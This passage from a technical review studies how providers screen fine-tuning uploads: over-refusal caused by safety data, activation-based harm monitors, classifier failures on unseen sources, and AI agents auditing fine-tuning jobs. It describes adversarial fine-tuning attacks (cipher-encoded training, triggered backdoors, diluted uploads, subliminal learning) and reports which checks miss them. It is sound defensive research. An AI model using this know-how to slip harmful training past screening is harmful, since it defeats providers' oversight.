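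Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase encourages the model to react to superficial cues in the request. This is a problem for a provider that counts refusals by keyword, because the count would include the phrases that did the most damage in this experiment but miss every refusal of a harmful request that explains the danger instead.

Training on safety data alone is the far end of the range. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial harmful prompts cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 11.5 percent to between 2.1 and 3.1 percent, but raised refusals of plain benign prompts from 4.5 percent to between 32 and 36 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model refused about half of the benign prompts after training.

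A provider therefore needs to know what share of an upload consists of refusals, as well as whether it has any. But in the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, the number and share of refusals rose together, so their results can't show which one matters. *STAR-1* (2025) comes closer to separating them. It kept 1,000 safety examples and added up to 915 harmless requests with answers, meant to counteract overrefusal. On average, two models avoided needless refusals 78.1 percent of the time, up from 68.9 percent, while their safety rate fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), the best balance came from 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 aimed at overrefusal.

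To prevent needless refusals, the harmless examples apparently have to resemble the refused requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identified the cues in harmful training requests that set off refusals and matched its harmless examples to them. Models trained with these examples refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained with ordinary Alpaca instructions. An upload that is 5 percent refusals could therefore cause more needless refusals than one that is 20 percent refusals, if the second upload also includes answered questions about killing weeds and blowing up balloons and the first does not. Researchers have also studied training data built to cause needless refusals as a deliberate attack on a model's availability.

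### Safety data that make a model less safe

Customers usually start from a model that already refuses harmful requests, and *DataRx* (2026) tested this setting. It fine-tuned three such models on seven ordinary tasks, from mathematics to translation, adding one example from a safety dataset for every 100 task examples. Without the safety examples, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 20.2 percent of the time on average. The rate was 7.5 percent with random examples from the Aegis dataset and 59.2 percent with random examples from BeaverTails. The rates for Qwen2.5 and Mistral moved in the same directions. BeaverTails raised them by less than it raised Llama's, but Aegis cut Mistral's by far more percentage points, from 78.8 to 37.8 percent.

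*DataRx* attributes the increase to noisy samples in BeaverTails. That dataset contains unsafe pairs as well as safe ones, so a random sample should include harmful answers as well as refusals. A customer who adds "safety data" in good faith could make the model unsafe this way, even if that data is only 1 percent of the file, and a provider that exempted such data from screening would miss the problem. When the added data did make models safer, it generally also made them refuse more harmless requests.

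### Separating harmfulness from refusal inside the model

One proposed way to avoid confusing refusal with danger is to examine a model's activations instead of its written output. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied two positions in the input to three chat models: the last token of the user's request, and a position a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that open the model's reply.

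They averaged the model's activations separately for harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered, then compared its mistakes with these averages. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model had answered mostly resembled those for refused harmful ones, and activations for harmless requests that it had refused resembled those for answered harmless ones. Just before the reply, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

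An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supported this reading. They asked the model whether each of a set of harmless requests could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the difference between activations for refused and accepted requests generally left the answer at "No", although it made the model refuse ordinary requests.

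Latent Guard, the detector they built on this result, compares a new request with the two averages. If $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ at the end of the request, and $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$ are the averages for harmful and harmless requests, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{+})-\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{-})\Big]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the cosine measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. A positive score means harmful. The averages need only 100 examples of each kind, and the score is as cheap to compute as a linear probe's.

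The table shows the percentage of requests that each guard classified correctly, with Llama Guard 3 first and Latent Guard second. Every column includes only requests that the model itself had handled wrongly.

| Model | Jailbreak, adversarial suffix | Jailbreak, persuasion | Jailbreak, template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 41.6 | 76.0 / 100.0 | 84.4 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 93.9 |
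| Llama 3 8B | 99.2 / 91.0 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 37.3 / 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 97.8 / 100.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 | 59.4 / 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. However, Zhao and colleagues tested each guard at its default threshold, not at a common false-positive rate, and the only harmless text in these comparisons is the small set that the models had refused.

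### The October 2026 re-examination

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the comparison at equal false-positive rates. They tested 15 open models from four developers and 38 monitors, which varied in method, in which of the two positions they used, and in training set size (100 to 2,000 examples per class). The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, most of them existing requests reworded to look like the opposite class.

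The tests compared how many harmful requests each monitor caught with how many its model refused, since refusals also work as a detector. If a model refused 24 harmless requests, its monitor's threshold was set to flag the same number. The median model refused 4.5 percent of the harmless requests. Medians for the harmful requests are below.

| Detector | Training examples per class | Harmful requests caught (%) |
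|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | none | 32.1 |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 100 | 22.5 |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 2,000 | 24.1 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 2,000 | 23.9 |
| Linear probe, end of request | 2,000 | 31.5 |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 2,000 | 32.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | as released | 39.5 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 100 | 43.9 |

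In 13 of the 15 models, Latent Guard as published caught fewer harmful requests than the model itself refused, and in the other two it did not catch more. Training it on twenty times as much data barely helped. The linear probe did better than Latent Guard, but no better than a classifier trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples. These embeddings are numerical summaries of the text made by a separate small model.

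Moving Latent Guard to the position just before the reply put it ahead of refusal in 12 models. To find out what it was detecting there, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that model A's monitor scores a request that only A refused above one that only B refused, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B's monitor with the roles exchanged. They combined the two as

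$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both monitors scored the text identically, anything that helped one would hurt the other, and $\Pi$ would be zero. $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, so the better detector's scores largely reflected whether its own model would refuse.

Its lead over refusal is also partly an artefact of how the researchers identified refusals. They matched stock phrases, which has the same weakness as the keyword rule, and counted everything else as an answer. Another model judged 135 of these supposed answers to harmful requests and found that only 13 gave harmful help. The rest were mostly partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that were worded differently.

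The linear probe applied before the reply got worse with more harm labels. It beat refusal by 8.2 percentage points with 100 examples per class but trailed it by 2.5 points with 2,000, as its scores became less tied to the model's decision. At the end of the request, the larger training set gave the probe one clear advantage over the embedding classifier in ranking persuasively worded requests, which it did better in all 15 models. The probe also handled harmless requests with alarming words much better, but at the threshold that produced this gain, it flagged 59 percent of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping. Karne's retraining experiments similarly reduced one kind of error while increasing another.

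The finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately still holds, and now has evidence from 15 models instead of three. The claim that Latent Guard matches or beats Llama Guard 3 does not hold, because Llama Guard caught more in every model at the matched rate. The earlier scores on persuasive requests may still be correct. Persuasive wording hardly changed how Llama Guard ranked requests, but it lowered their scores, so at the default threshold the guard flagged only 11 percent of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. A provider can correct this by resetting the threshold, but comparing guards at their default thresholds doesn't show that.

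Zhao and colleagues also found that Latent Guard's scores for harmful requests barely changed after they fine-tuned the models on up to 400 harmful examples. The re-examination used models as released, so it did not test this result. The result would matter little for screening uploads, since a provider can score the file with the original model before training.

Latent Guard has a more basic problem with data that contains many refusals, because it classifies only the prompt. Both of the positions it uses come before the response, so it would give the same score to a good refusal and a contradicted one if they answered the same prompt.

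### Labels for refusal-laden uploads

A classifier for these uploads needs separate labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response declines it, and whether the response contains harmful content. With these labels, it is possible to distinguish appropriate refusals from refusals of harmless requests and from responses that refuse but still include harmful content.

WildGuard already produces all three labels, and one of the comparison methods in *DataRx* used it to find refusals of harmful requests. But WildGuard's training data lack contradicted refusals. If Karne's rule about styles also applies here, the training data would need the same stock phrases in all three kinds of example, as well as refusals without stock phrases and alarming but harmless requests with proper answers.

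It is still unknown whether a classifier trained this way would work on real uploads. The dose experiments trained the model that gives the answers, not the classifier that screens the file, and the tests of Latent Guard used single requests. Accurate labels alone wouldn't determine how to handle needless refusals, because some customers want them. For example, a bank may train its assistant to decline requests for recipes. Telling the customer the share of such refusals and asking whether it is intended would be safer than rejecting the file.

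## Cross-source tests: performance on data the classifier has not seen

A classifier usually misses more of the harmful text and flags more of the harmless text when the data come from a source not in its training set. An in-distribution test can't measure this decline because its data come from the same sources as the training set.

### How a dataset becomes a shortcut

Public datasets often contain only harmful or only benign text. AdvBench, for instance, has only harmful requests, and Dolly has only ordinary instructions. A classifier trained on these two can fit the labels perfectly by learning which dataset each example came from. If the harmful examples were all short questions and the benign ones were all long e-mails, a classifier could label every example correctly by length alone. It would then flag a customer's file of trivia questions and pass a harmful answer several pages long.

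A source hold-out can show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as text length, that works only for the datasets it was trained on. The researcher removes every example of one dataset before training and then tests the classifier on that dataset, where such a shortcut fails. A random split, which sets aside a random share of all the examples for testing, does not reveal the shortcut, because length works as well on those examples as it did in training.

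*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two designs on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 to hold out. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones and six contain both. A prompt's source is therefore a strong clue to its label. Guessing the more common label in each prompt's dataset would be right about 90 percent of the time.

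The source of a prompt is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from a language model's activations. It was correct for 89.1 percent of prompts with the raw activations and 96.6 percent with features extracted from them.

### Recall on unseen sources

For the main experiment, Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four open models, leaving out one dataset each time, and pooled the results. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares this test on left-out datasets with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts randomly into five parts and tests on each part once.

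| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, random splits | AUC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the probe ranks 0.4 percent of pairs in the wrong order under random splits and 8.8 percent, or 22 times as many, on a dataset it has not seen.

Some of the drop could be an artefact of pooling, which puts scores from separately trained probes on one scale. Fomin had little choice but to pool them, because an AUC needs both classes and 11 of the 17 datasets have only one. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by very different amounts. On two datasets with both labels, it fell from 95.8 to 77.8 percent on one and from 97.9 to 96.7 percent on the other.

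The results below show how much the Llama probe's recall depends on the source. They cover the six datasets with only malicious prompts, with each dataset held out in turn and a threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Kind of prompt | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in a tool's output | 98.9 |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4 |
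| LLMail | Instructions hidden in e-mails | 71.4 |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8 |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8 |

Recall differs by 48 points between AdvBench and HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. The ranking of datasets by recall also depends on the model that supplies the activations. One probe caught 98.9 percent of InjecAgent with Llama but none of it with the smallest Qwen model.

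Classifiers that take the text itself as input also have lower recall on new sources. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, IBM's guardrail benchmark, trained four of them and tested each on familiar sources and on nine datasets excluded from training. The test set from familiar sources had 1,844 malicious and 9,543 benign prompts, and the set from unseen sources had 376 malicious and 10,327 benign prompts. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported recall and precision.

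| Classifier | Recall, familiar (%) | Recall, unseen (%) | False positives, familiar (%) | False positives, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 61.8 | 39.6 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| BERT | 91.7 | 74.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2 | 85.9 | 75.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| DeBERTa | 96.3 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

With 376 malicious prompts, chance alone can shift these unseen recalls by several points. For a recall $R$ measured on $n$ harmful items, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

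$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

which is 4 points when $R$ is 0.8 and $n$ is 376. BERT's fall of 17 points is far outside that margin. DeBERTa's fall of 5 points is also too large to be chance, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. One of the harmful sources supplied only 18 prompts, and a recall of 80 percent on those alone would carry a margin of 18 points.

Even the 4-point margin is too narrow for a provider, because it applies only to more prompts from the same few sources. Recall across Fomin's six malicious datasets has a standard deviation of 21 points, and adding prompts from sources already in the test does not reduce that spread.

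Part of the fall may also come from harder prompts. The IBM researchers also tested several released guards that they had not trained, so the split between familiar and unseen datasets did not apply to these guards. Llama Guard 2's recall still fell from 73.3 percent on one set to 49.7 percent on the other, while Granite Guardian 3.0's rose from 91.6 to 94.4 percent. A drop between two test sets therefore doesn't measure only how badly a classifier generalises.

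The losses are much larger when the training data come from only two sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven open models, using benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8 percent on held-out prompts from the same two sources. On new harmful sources, the classifiers caught 0 to 30.5 percent of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4 percent of those in AdvBench.

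Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, so their results are roughly comparable. Wang and colleagues caught 41.7 or 15.2 percent of AdvBench, depending on the harmful training source. Fomin's probe, trained on all the other datasets in the benchmark, caught 90.8 percent. The greater variety of training sources probably explains much of the difference, although the two classifiers also differed in type and training method.

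Ham and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, then tested it on harmful prompts from five sources. The harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench in every test, so only the harmful source changed. For comparison, they ran two existing guards and their own refusal-based teacher model on the same prompts. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Detector | BeaverTails | JailbreakBench | ToxicChat | Adversarial suffixes | Machine-written jailbreaks |
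|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83.5 | 69.8 | 75.7 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 64.1 | 88.7 | 57.0 | 89.7 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 67.8 | 74.7 | 44.4 | 81.0 | 52.2 |
| Refusal-based teacher | 93.4 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 92.9 | 82.1 |

The linear classifier did best on BeaverTails, the source it was trained on. F1 understates how much worse it did on the other sources. If each test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and the false-positive rate was 10 percent, the fall in F1 from 83.5 to 48.4 would mean a fall in recall from about 79 to 35 percent. Flagging every prompt on a balanced test would give an F1 of 66.7, higher than the linear classifier scored on two of the five sources.

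The teacher model's worst score was 79.8, although it also trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca. The training sources alone therefore don't determine how much performance drops on unseen data. Ham and colleagues adjusted the model itself to separate harmful from harmless prompts, whereas the linear classifier used the activations unchanged. Because they designed the teacher and chose the comparison, an independent test might be less favourable to it.

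### False alarms on unseen sources

New benign sources are as much of a problem as new harmful ones. When Fomin held out each of the five benign datasets in turn, the Llama probe flagged 17.4 percent of the Enron collection, which consists of e-mails from an energy company, and 0.4, 2.0, 4.9 and 7.6 percent of the other four. The Enron rate was 0.8 percent when the training data included other Enron e-mails. If a company uploads its own correspondence for fine-tuning, that data is also new to the classifier.

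In the IBM benchmark, BERT's precision fell from 97 percent on familiar sources to 47 percent on unseen ones. Part of the drop occurred because the unseen test had a smaller share of malicious prompts. Even if the false-positive rate had stayed at about 0.5 percent, precision would have fallen to 83 percent at the new recall. The rest of the drop occurred because the false-positive rate rose more than fivefold. DeBERTa kept most of its recall on the new sources, but its false-positive rate rose about sevenfold.

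Customers' files can differ even more. Ham and colleagues ran their teacher model as a filter on simulated uploads, each containing harmless prompts from a different ordinary dataset. Among these harmless prompts, it flagged 0.1 percent of news items to sort by topic, 2.3 percent of maths problems, 4.7 percent of sentences to classify by sentiment and 23.0 percent of the general instructions in AlpacaEval. A customer with 5,000 clean examples like those in AlpacaEval would lose about 1,150 of them. This range is far wider than the spread of one percentage point between customers assumed in the calculation for diluted uploads.

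The same filter caught at least 99.9 percent of the harmful prompts in every upload. Those prompts came from BeaverTails, as did the filter's harmful training data, although Ham and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in both the uploads and the training data. The comparison across five sources suggests that the filter would catch a smaller share of harmful text from other sources.

### What the classifiers respond to

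A fall in accuracy shows that a classifier relies on something specific to its sources, but doesn't identify what that is. To find out, Wang and colleagues ran a controlled test in which GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about making a bomb becomes one about making bread. A classifier that had learned to detect harm should label the rewritten prompts benign.

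Accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. The correct label for the cleaned prompts is benign, so every error is a false alarm. The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, which kept their harmless meaning but changed how the instructions were worded. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the classifiers flagged when their benign training data came from Alpaca.

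| Model | Harmful source | Cleaned prompts flagged (%) | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

The control shows that the form of a prompt can set off these classifiers without any harmful content. Content may still matter, since they flagged fewer of the cleaned prompts than of the originals. The control doesn't directly measure recall on harmful text in an unfamiliar form, so the evidence for that comes from the separate test on HarmBench and AdvBench.

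Two features of the experiment probably make the contrast larger. First, the reported percentages are too fine-grained to come from the held-out fifth of each dataset alone, so the cleaned prompts apparently include near-copies of text that the classifier was trained to label harmful. Second, the recovery after paraphrasing may occur because the classifier detects that the prompts are harmless, or only because these classifiers tend to label unfamiliar text benign, as their low recall on new sources shows. Measuring recall on the original harmful prompts, paraphrased in the same way, would separate the two explanations.

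Other results support the idea that the classifiers' accuracy comes mostly from surface features. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words or short word sequences, reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy on familiar sources. The activation classifiers flagged 40 to 80 percent of the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether each prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5 percent of prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in these collections, but the small classifiers trained on their activations had learned a simpler rule.

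Fomin looked for shortcuts inside the probe. A sparse autoencoder first converts the activations into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time, so that each feature ideally stands for one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on every dataset, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

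A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. One feature with a strong link to malicious prompts had a retention of 0.03, so nearly all its weight came from a single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as dataset shortcuts. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, and would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

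Deleting the 14 features changed the AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A broader intervention, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. Detection of hidden instructions improved by 21.4 points in the LLMail e-mails but worsened by 34.4 points in InjecAgent's tool outputs. The signals for source and for harm apparently overlap, so a provider can't simply remove the first without affecting the second.

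Fomin tried seven remedies, including removing these directions, giving small datasets more weight, and training the probe against an adversary that predicts the dataset. The best one raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points. None added new text, so they don't test Karne's approach of training on harmless examples that match the style of the harmful ones.

### New harmful sources with a familiar benign one

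A cross-source test can use new sources for only one class of data. *Reflex-Guard* trained its classifiers on harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming collection and benign prompts from AlpacaEval. The 2,568 harmful test prompts came from three other collections, one of them in Bengali, but the 2,000 benign test prompts also came from AlpacaEval.

A classifier that had learned only to recognise AlpacaEval, and labelled everything else harmful, would get an almost perfect score on this test. Its recall would be high and its false-positive rate low, because all the benign test prompts resemble AlpacaEval and none of the harmful ones do. It would also flag nearly every file that a real customer uploads. The test can't distinguish this classifier from a good one, but it could if it included a few thousand benign prompts from any other source.

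The reported numbers are also hard to use because they conflict. The best classifier had a recall of 95.9 percent and a precision of 95.2 percent at a threshold of 0.25, which together imply about 120 false alarms among the 2,000 benign prompts. But in the analysis of thresholds, the highest score for any benign test prompt is 0.027, which would mean no false alarms. The harmful test set is also less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers expanded two of its three collections from 415 prompts to 1,600, mostly by rewording them.

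### Attack styles that are new to the classifier

A new source may still contain a familiar kind of attack, so holding out sources doesn't show how a classifier handles a new kind. Fomin tested this by also holding out whole categories. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1 percent with one dataset held out to 44.6 percent with the category held out. AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so when only one of them was missing, the probe could learn much of what it needed from the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the category changed accuracy by about one point. The datasets in those categories apparently had too little in common for training on one to improve accuracy on another.

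The threshold has to be fixed before such a test. *Reflex-Guard* used validation data to choose a threshold of 0.25, at which its classifier caught none of 60 prompts that hide a request inside a harmless-looking structure. It then examined the scores and found that a threshold of 0.03 would have caught all 60, 0.04 would have caught 75 percent, and 0.07 would have caught none. The 0 percent result at the original threshold is the one that applies to a provider meeting a new style for the first time, because the provider has no scores from which to pick the right threshold.

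*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR). In these attacks, the customer trains the model to exchange harmful questions and answers in an encoded form, so that the examples look harmless to human reviewers and content filters. The test set has seven models from successful attacks and six from ordinary fine-tuning, all separate from the training data. Some variants of the encodings, and some whole families of them, appear only in the test set.

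One study trained a linear probe on activations from several fine-tuned models and used it to classify the queries that people send to a finished model. The probe's detection accuracy was above 99 percent, including on unseen variants and families, with false-positive rates that the study describes as low to moderate. At any given false-positive rate, the probe caught more harmful queries than a separate frontier model that watched for encoded messages, and more than the fine-tuned model did when asked to check its own input. This held both on average and on the attack where each method did worst.

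The result is encouraging because a probe trained on some attacks transferred to others. But the number of attacks matters more than the number of queries. A method that succeeds on seven out of seven attacks could still have a true success rate as low as 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, assuming the attacks are independent draws from everything an attacker might try. The harmful queries in the test also all derive from AdvBench, so their subjects vary much less than the kinds of attack.

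CIFR doesn't show that a text classifier can catch these attacks in an uploaded file. The probe uses the activations of a model that has already learned the encoding, while a classifier that screens the upload before training has only the text, which the attacker designed to look harmless.

### From prompts to uploads

Only two of these works concern fine-tuning, and neither tests a classifier on complete training examples. The table shows each classifier's input and which parts of its test data are new.

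| Work | What the classifier reads | New harmful sources | New benign sources | New attack styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Prompts to chatbots and agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate test |
| Wang and colleagues | Chat prompts | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately |
| *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* | Chat prompts | Yes | Yes | Not tested separately |
| *Reflex-Guard* | Chat prompts | Yes | No | Yes, with one threshold changed afterwards |
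| Ham and colleagues, filter on uploads | Prompts in a customer's file | No | Yes | No |
| Ham and colleagues, comparison of detectors | Prompts | Yes, except BeaverTails | Yes | Not tested separately |
| *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* | Queries to a fine-tuned model | Not varied | Yes | Yes |

The reasoning about shortcuts applies fully to uploads because it depends only on how the researcher assembles the data. Performance will probably also fall on uploads from unseen sources, since such losses appear with word counts, encoders and probes, and with models from several developers.

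The sizes don't carry over. The response in a training example might help the classifier, but it might also create new shortcuts. If one language model wrote all the harmful responses and people wrote all the benign ones, the classifier could learn to recognise machine-written text instead of harmful content. Response length, system instructions and the formatting template could also reveal the source.

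Errors also cluster in particular uploads, because one customer's examples tend to share a style. If that style resembles the Enron e-mails in Fomin's experiment, the classifier may flag a sixth of the examples in a clean file.

### A protocol for testing an upload classifier

A better test would hold out harmful sources, benign sources and attack styles separately. Nobody appears to have published such a test for fine-tuning uploads, but the methods above are enough to design one.

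1. Group the examples by source before splitting them. For real uploads, the natural group is the customer, so no customer's files should appear in both training and test data. Remove near-duplicates across groups as well. Fomin found that 10.5 percent of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them benign.
2. Hold out several harmful sources whose attack styles remain in the training data. Compare recall on these sources with recall on unused examples from the training sources. The difference is the loss from a new source.
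3. Hold out several benign sources, preferably from different industries, and measure the false-positive rate on each. Include text that a careless classifier would flag, such as medical notes, crime reports and good refusals.
4. Hold out each attack style in turn, removing it from every training source. Merged examples and contradicted refusals should count as styles of their own. Where possible, test the missing style on sources that supplied other examples for training, so that only the style is new.
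5. Set the threshold on a separate pool of benign uploads, for instance at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and keep it there for every test. If someone changes it after seeing test scores, the changed classifier needs new test data.
6. Report recall for each style and source at that threshold, together with the false-positive rate for each benign source. Include the worst results as well as the averages.

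With the threshold fixed, the researcher can measure separately how much recall falls and how much false alarms rise, without testing every combination of sources. AUC and F1 each combine both kinds of error, so a reader can't tell from a lower score whether the classifier missed more attacks or flagged more honest customers.

Results might look like this, with invented recall figures for one threshold.

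| Kind of harmful example | Familiar source and style (%) | New source, familiar style (%) | Familiar source, new style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 96 | 88 | 81 |
| Merged with benign text | 84 | 71 | 35 |
| Contradicted refusal | 80 | 74 | 28 |

These results show that a provider would gain little from collecting more sources of openly harmful text and much more from adding merged examples and contradicted refusals to the training data. It should still expect to miss most attacks in a style that nobody has thought of yet. The provider could not learn any of this from the average recall over the first column, which is 87 percent.

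Two simple checks can expose a shortcut before the full test. One is to train a second classifier to name the source of each example, as Fomin did. If it succeeds easily and most sources have only one label, a high score on a random split is weak evidence that the original classifier detects harm. The other is to take harmful examples that the classifier has not trained on and rewrite them into harmless ones of the same form, as Wang and colleagues did. A person should check the rewritten text, since a language model may leave something harmful in it or turn it into nonsense.

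Measuring a recall of about 80 percent to within 4 points takes roughly 400 harmful examples for each style, and measuring the false-positive rate takes a benign pool about as large as Karne's 10,000 prompts. Paraphrases and rows from one template add much less information than independent examples. Results vary more between sources than within them, so a researcher who can collect only 400 examples in total would learn more from 40 in each of ten sources than from 400 in one.

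## Audits of fine-tuning jobs and signals beyond the text

A text classifier can't flag harm that is absent from the text, however varied its training data. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a study by Davies, Winsor and colleagues published by the UK AI Security Institute, shows that checks on single examples are limited in principle, because examples that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. But a provider also has the whole upload, the original model and, once training ends, the fine-tuned model, and it can compare them before the customer gets access.

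### An AI agent as auditor

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all three to an AI agent, a language model that chooses and uses tools over many turns. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no extra training. It investigated each job and rated its risk from 0 to 10. Any job rated at or above a chosen threshold counted as adversarial.

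The researchers ran 13 jobs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were adversarial:

- two that teach the model to drop its refusals when a particular instruction is present
- one that uses insecure code to cause emergent misalignment
- one that ties the same misbehaviour to a trigger
- two that teach the model to exchange messages in an encoded form
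- one that trains on number sequences written by a misaligned model, which can pass on that model's traits (subliminal learning)
- one that hides 10 adversarial examples among 990 ordinary ones

The five benign jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer (a public set of prompts and responses rated for quality), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material. Several were deliberately hard cases. All the jobs got past OpenAI's existing checks.

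Egler and colleagues also ran the attack datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. It flagged the most examples in the two datasets built from HelpSteer, where it flagged 10.75 percent of the ordinary examples, including a passage reflecting on what death is. In the diluted upload, none of the flagged examples were among the adversarial 1 percent.

On that upload, the tool therefore had a recall of zero and a false-positive rate above 10 percent. By the formula for the expected flagged share, adding the adversarial examples to HelpSteer slightly lowered that share, so no limit on the number of flags could have rejected the upload while accepting HelpSteer alone. Judged as text, each of the ten examples is harmless, so the tool classified them correctly.

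### Which tools helped the agent

The agent could read the dataset one example at a time, query the original and fine-tuned models, and run the HEx-PHI benchmark on either. It could also adapt the benchmark to a suspected attack, for instance by adding an instruction found in the training data. A summary tool used a smaller model to read the dataset in blocks of 100 examples and report the suspicious ones. The agent could also run Python code, which it used mostly for encoding and decoding.

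The agent audited each of the 13 jobs 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 260 audits per set and more than 1,400 in the whole study. The table gives the percentage of adversarial audits the agent detected at three false-positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
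| Dataset | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Dataset, questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Dataset, questions, summaries | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The agent's best detection rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate was 56.2 percent, using all the tools in the last row. Reading the dataset was the most useful single tool because it gave the agent ideas about what to test. Without it, questioning the models was almost useless. Many of these attacks appear only when someone queries the model the way the attacker intends, so an attacked model looks fairly safe on a standard benchmark.

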